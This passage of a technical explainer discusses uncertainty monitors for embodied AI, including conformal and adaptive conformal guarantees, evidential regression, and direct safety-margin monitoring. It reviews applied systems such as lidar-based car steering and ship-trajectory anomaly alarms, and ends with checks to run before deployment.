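*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) lists several responses to rising uncertainty: reducing autonomy, staying within a restricted area, asking a person to intervene, or switching to a conservative controller. The time available rules some of them out. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a crane 28 metres ahead in about two seconds. That gives a driver who was not watching the road very little time to take over, so braking or relying on another sensor makes more sense.

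*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that for each monitored condition, builders write down the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. Engineers can easily overlook the deadline when they develop a detector on stored images, because a late alarm counts the same as an early one there.

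The fallback must also work without the output that triggered it. In *PROOF* (2026), a legged robot with a depth camera uses a network that predicts terrain features and a variance for them. High variance activates a gate that makes the robot walk without vision. Training the visual features towards zero did not give a clean enough signal, because leftover values could still affect the robot's movements, so the network also learned from explicit examples how to act without vision.

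### What the conformal guarantee covers

The 5% limit on false alarms holds even if the epistemic variance doesn't indicate whether an image is unfamiliar. A random score would also meet the limit, but it would catch only 5% of cranes. The guarantee covers only familiar images, so the engineers have to measure the detection rate separately.

Conformal calibration can also give an interval for the distance itself. The engineers divide each held-out error by the Student-t width that the network predicted for that image, then rank the 999 ratios. If the 900th smallest is 2.1, they use γ ± 2.1 widths. For new images from the same source, this interval contains the true distance at least 90% of the time. The calibration also corrects a constant error in scale. If the network had predicted widths half as large, the 900th smallest ratio would have been 4.2 and the intervals would be the same.

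Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the held-out images are equally likely to occur in any order. Unlike an ordinary road image, an image of a crane violates this condition, so there is no limit on how often the interval misses for cranes, which are the kind of input the monitor is meant to catch. For the alarm threshold, the crane should rank high, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also push the false-alarm rate far above 5%.

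Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction with a target miss rate of 10%. The method doesn't require exchangeability because it adjusts the interval after each outcome. After every miss, it lowers its working miss rate by 0.0045, which widens later intervals, and after every hit it raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine hits balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% whatever the inputs. With these settings, the theory still allows the actual miss rate to differ from the target by 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. All the misses could fall on the few frames that show a crane. The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, which a car with only a camera often can't provide.

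### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is not an alarm for errors, and neither is an alarm for accidents. Any of these can occur without the others:

| Situation | Unfamiliar input | Wrong prediction | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple van, distance correct | Yes | No | No |
| Crane parked well off the road, distance wrong by 10 m | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crane ahead, distance overestimated by 10 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
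| Common car in fog, 12 m nearer than estimated but still far away | No | Yes | No |
| Common car ahead, distance correct, car following too closely | No | No | Yes |

Lin and colleagues used a simulated cart that balances a pole to show that unfamiliar behaviour is not always unsafe. A small neural network pushes the cart left or right. They counted a run as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, ran 100 simulations for each setting, and measured how closely the resulting movements resembled those in the training environment. The controller coped well on average with different masses, but did worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths. For many settings, the resemblance dropped sharply while the system stayed safe, so a monitor that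 flagged every unfamiliar movement would have raised many needless alarms.

They therefore monitor the safety property directly. For a car, their system predicts the path over the next five time steps and calculates the margin, which is the smallest distance to any obstacle minus the required clearance. Adaptive conformal prediction supplies an allowance for error, and the alarm sounds if the predicted margin is smaller than that allowance. The system also retrains its path predictor on cases with large errors.

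In one test, a simulated small racing car lost five of its 21 lidar beams, which measure distance with laser light. Without the allowance or the retraining, the monitor predicted 48% of the safety violations. The allowance alone raised this to 56%, and retraining raised it to 94%, with an average warning of 4.75 time steps. In the full system, 76% of the alarms were correct. That share would probably be lower in ordinary driving, where collisions are much rarer than in these simulations.

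All of these tests were run in simulation, and the monitor had error-free information about the map, the car's state and the obstacles. The car with one camera lacks this information. If its network places the crane 10 metres too far away, a monitor that uses that distance will calculate a comfortable margin. Direct safety monitoring can reduce needless alarms, but the perception it relies on still has to be checked.

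### Applied systems

Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021) came closest to a test in operation. In *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, they equipped a Toyota Prius with a network that predicts steering from lidar, both for the car's current position and for points further along the road. When the car reaches a point, the system averages the predictions made for it from different places, with weights inversely proportional to their epistemic variances. If an earlier prediction has a variance of 1 and the current one 9, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

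This use suits the method because only the ratio of the variances matters. The steering values come from a separate output trained on the absolute error, so a poor evidential fit degrades them less.

Liu and colleagues drove the car on a test track and triggered lidar failures every 50 metres. They report that evidential weighting greatly reduced the need for a person to take over, whereas a plain average spread the effect of each failure over several steering commands, but they repeated the trials only twice. In another test, the car started at an angle to the road and had to recover within ten seconds. Evidential weighting and plain averaging both succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for an ordinary network without averaging. Neither test used an alarm threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate for either.

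*Leveraging Graph and Deep Learning Uncertainties to Detect Anomalous Trajectories* (Singh, Fowdur and colleagues, 2021) builds an alarm for unusual ship movements in the Baltic Sea. An evidential network predicts a ship's next position from ten earlier reports, one minute apart. Over 30 successive predictions, the monitor divides the smallest epistemic variance by the largest and flags the track if the ratio is below a threshold of 0.7 or 0.4. If the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the ratio is 0.03 and the monitor flags the track.

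The ratio sensibly removes the unreliable scale, but it detects only changes. A ship whose variance is high throughout the 30 predictions has a ratio near 1 and triggers no alarm. Singh and colleagues tested the method offline on recorded tracks. They had no labelled anomalies, so they could not measure accuracy or false alarms. Two artificially shifted tracks produced the expected jumps in variance, but on real data the monitor missed some tracks that looked odd and flagged others that looked normal. Their 2020 sea trial with a test ship tested only two evidential classifiers, one for sharp turns and one for lost signals.

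In their results, the evidential layer also made the network less accurate when it had no information about the usual shipping routes. More than 80% of its predictions were at least 30 kilometres off, while the same network without the layer had much smaller errors. With the route information, the evidential version was the most accurate.

*Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery* (Soleimany, Amini and colleagues, 2021) reports that evidential uncertainty correlated with prediction error and helped choose which molecules to add to the training data. It also improved the share of selected molecules that experiments confirmed, but that test was retrospective and doesn't show how the method performs in a new search. All of these uses need only a ranking by uncertainty.

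More recent monitors add little evidence about how evidential scores perform in operation. *PROOF* uses an ordinary predicted variance. *RoboMonitor* (2026) isn't evidential either, but it shows how a monitor can be tested in operation. In 40 trials with a real robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The monitor triggered no false recoveries in these trials or in 40 simulated ones, though 80 trials are too few to rule out a false-trigger rate of up to about 4% per trial.

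### Checks before deployment

Before they trust the alarm, the car's engineers can test for each known fault of evidential regression. Because the training loss does not determine ν, they should train perhaps ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights, along with versions that stop training earlier or later. They should then set a separate threshold for each network, using the same held-out images. If the networks flag largely different images at the same false-alarm rate, the alarm depends more on chance than on the data. Applying one network's threshold to the others would also show whether the engineers could keep a threshold after retraining.

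To test whether noise affects the estimate, the engineers can add random errors with a standard deviation of 3 metres to the measured distances for one type of road, then retrain the network. The aleatoric variance there should rise by about 9 square metres. ν should stay roughly the same, because the network has seen just as many images of that road. A sharp fall in ν would show that noise is affecting the estimate.

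To test how the amount of data affects the epistemic variance, the engineers train with 1%, 10% and 100% of the foggy images and leave everything else unchanged, including the number of weight updates. The epistemic variance for new foggy images should fall with each increase in data. If it stays flat, the engineers should use it only to rank images.

The unfamiliar test images should range from near shifts to far ones. An indoor photograph is a far shift, a vehicle type left out of training is a near one, and a slightly dirty lens is nearer still. The monitor built by Hashemi and colleagues, for example, flagged all 200 images from two other driving datasets, but only 7 to 9 of 100 familiar scenes with slight added noise, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. The noise was enough to make the network miss many objects, although it still found large ones. The other datasets might have been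 easy to tell apart from the familiar one, as rooms are from roads.

For near shifts, the engineers should use vehicle types that they did not use to choose λ or the threshold. They should count separate vehicles instead of frames, because three hundred frames of the same crane are close to a single test case. They should also record the distance error for every image, flagged or not, to find out whether the alarm detects wrong predictions or only unfamiliar inputs.

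Finally, an ordinary mean-and-variance network and an ensemble of three to five such networks should go through the same procedure, with thresholds set for the same false-alarm rate. If the ordinary network's variance catches as many unfamiliar vehicles, the evidential outputs add complexity without improving the alarm. If the ensemble catches substantially more, the engineers have to weigh the extra detections against the computing power it needs. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no released standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. Without one, the engineers would have to set their own pass mark, preferably before seeing the results.
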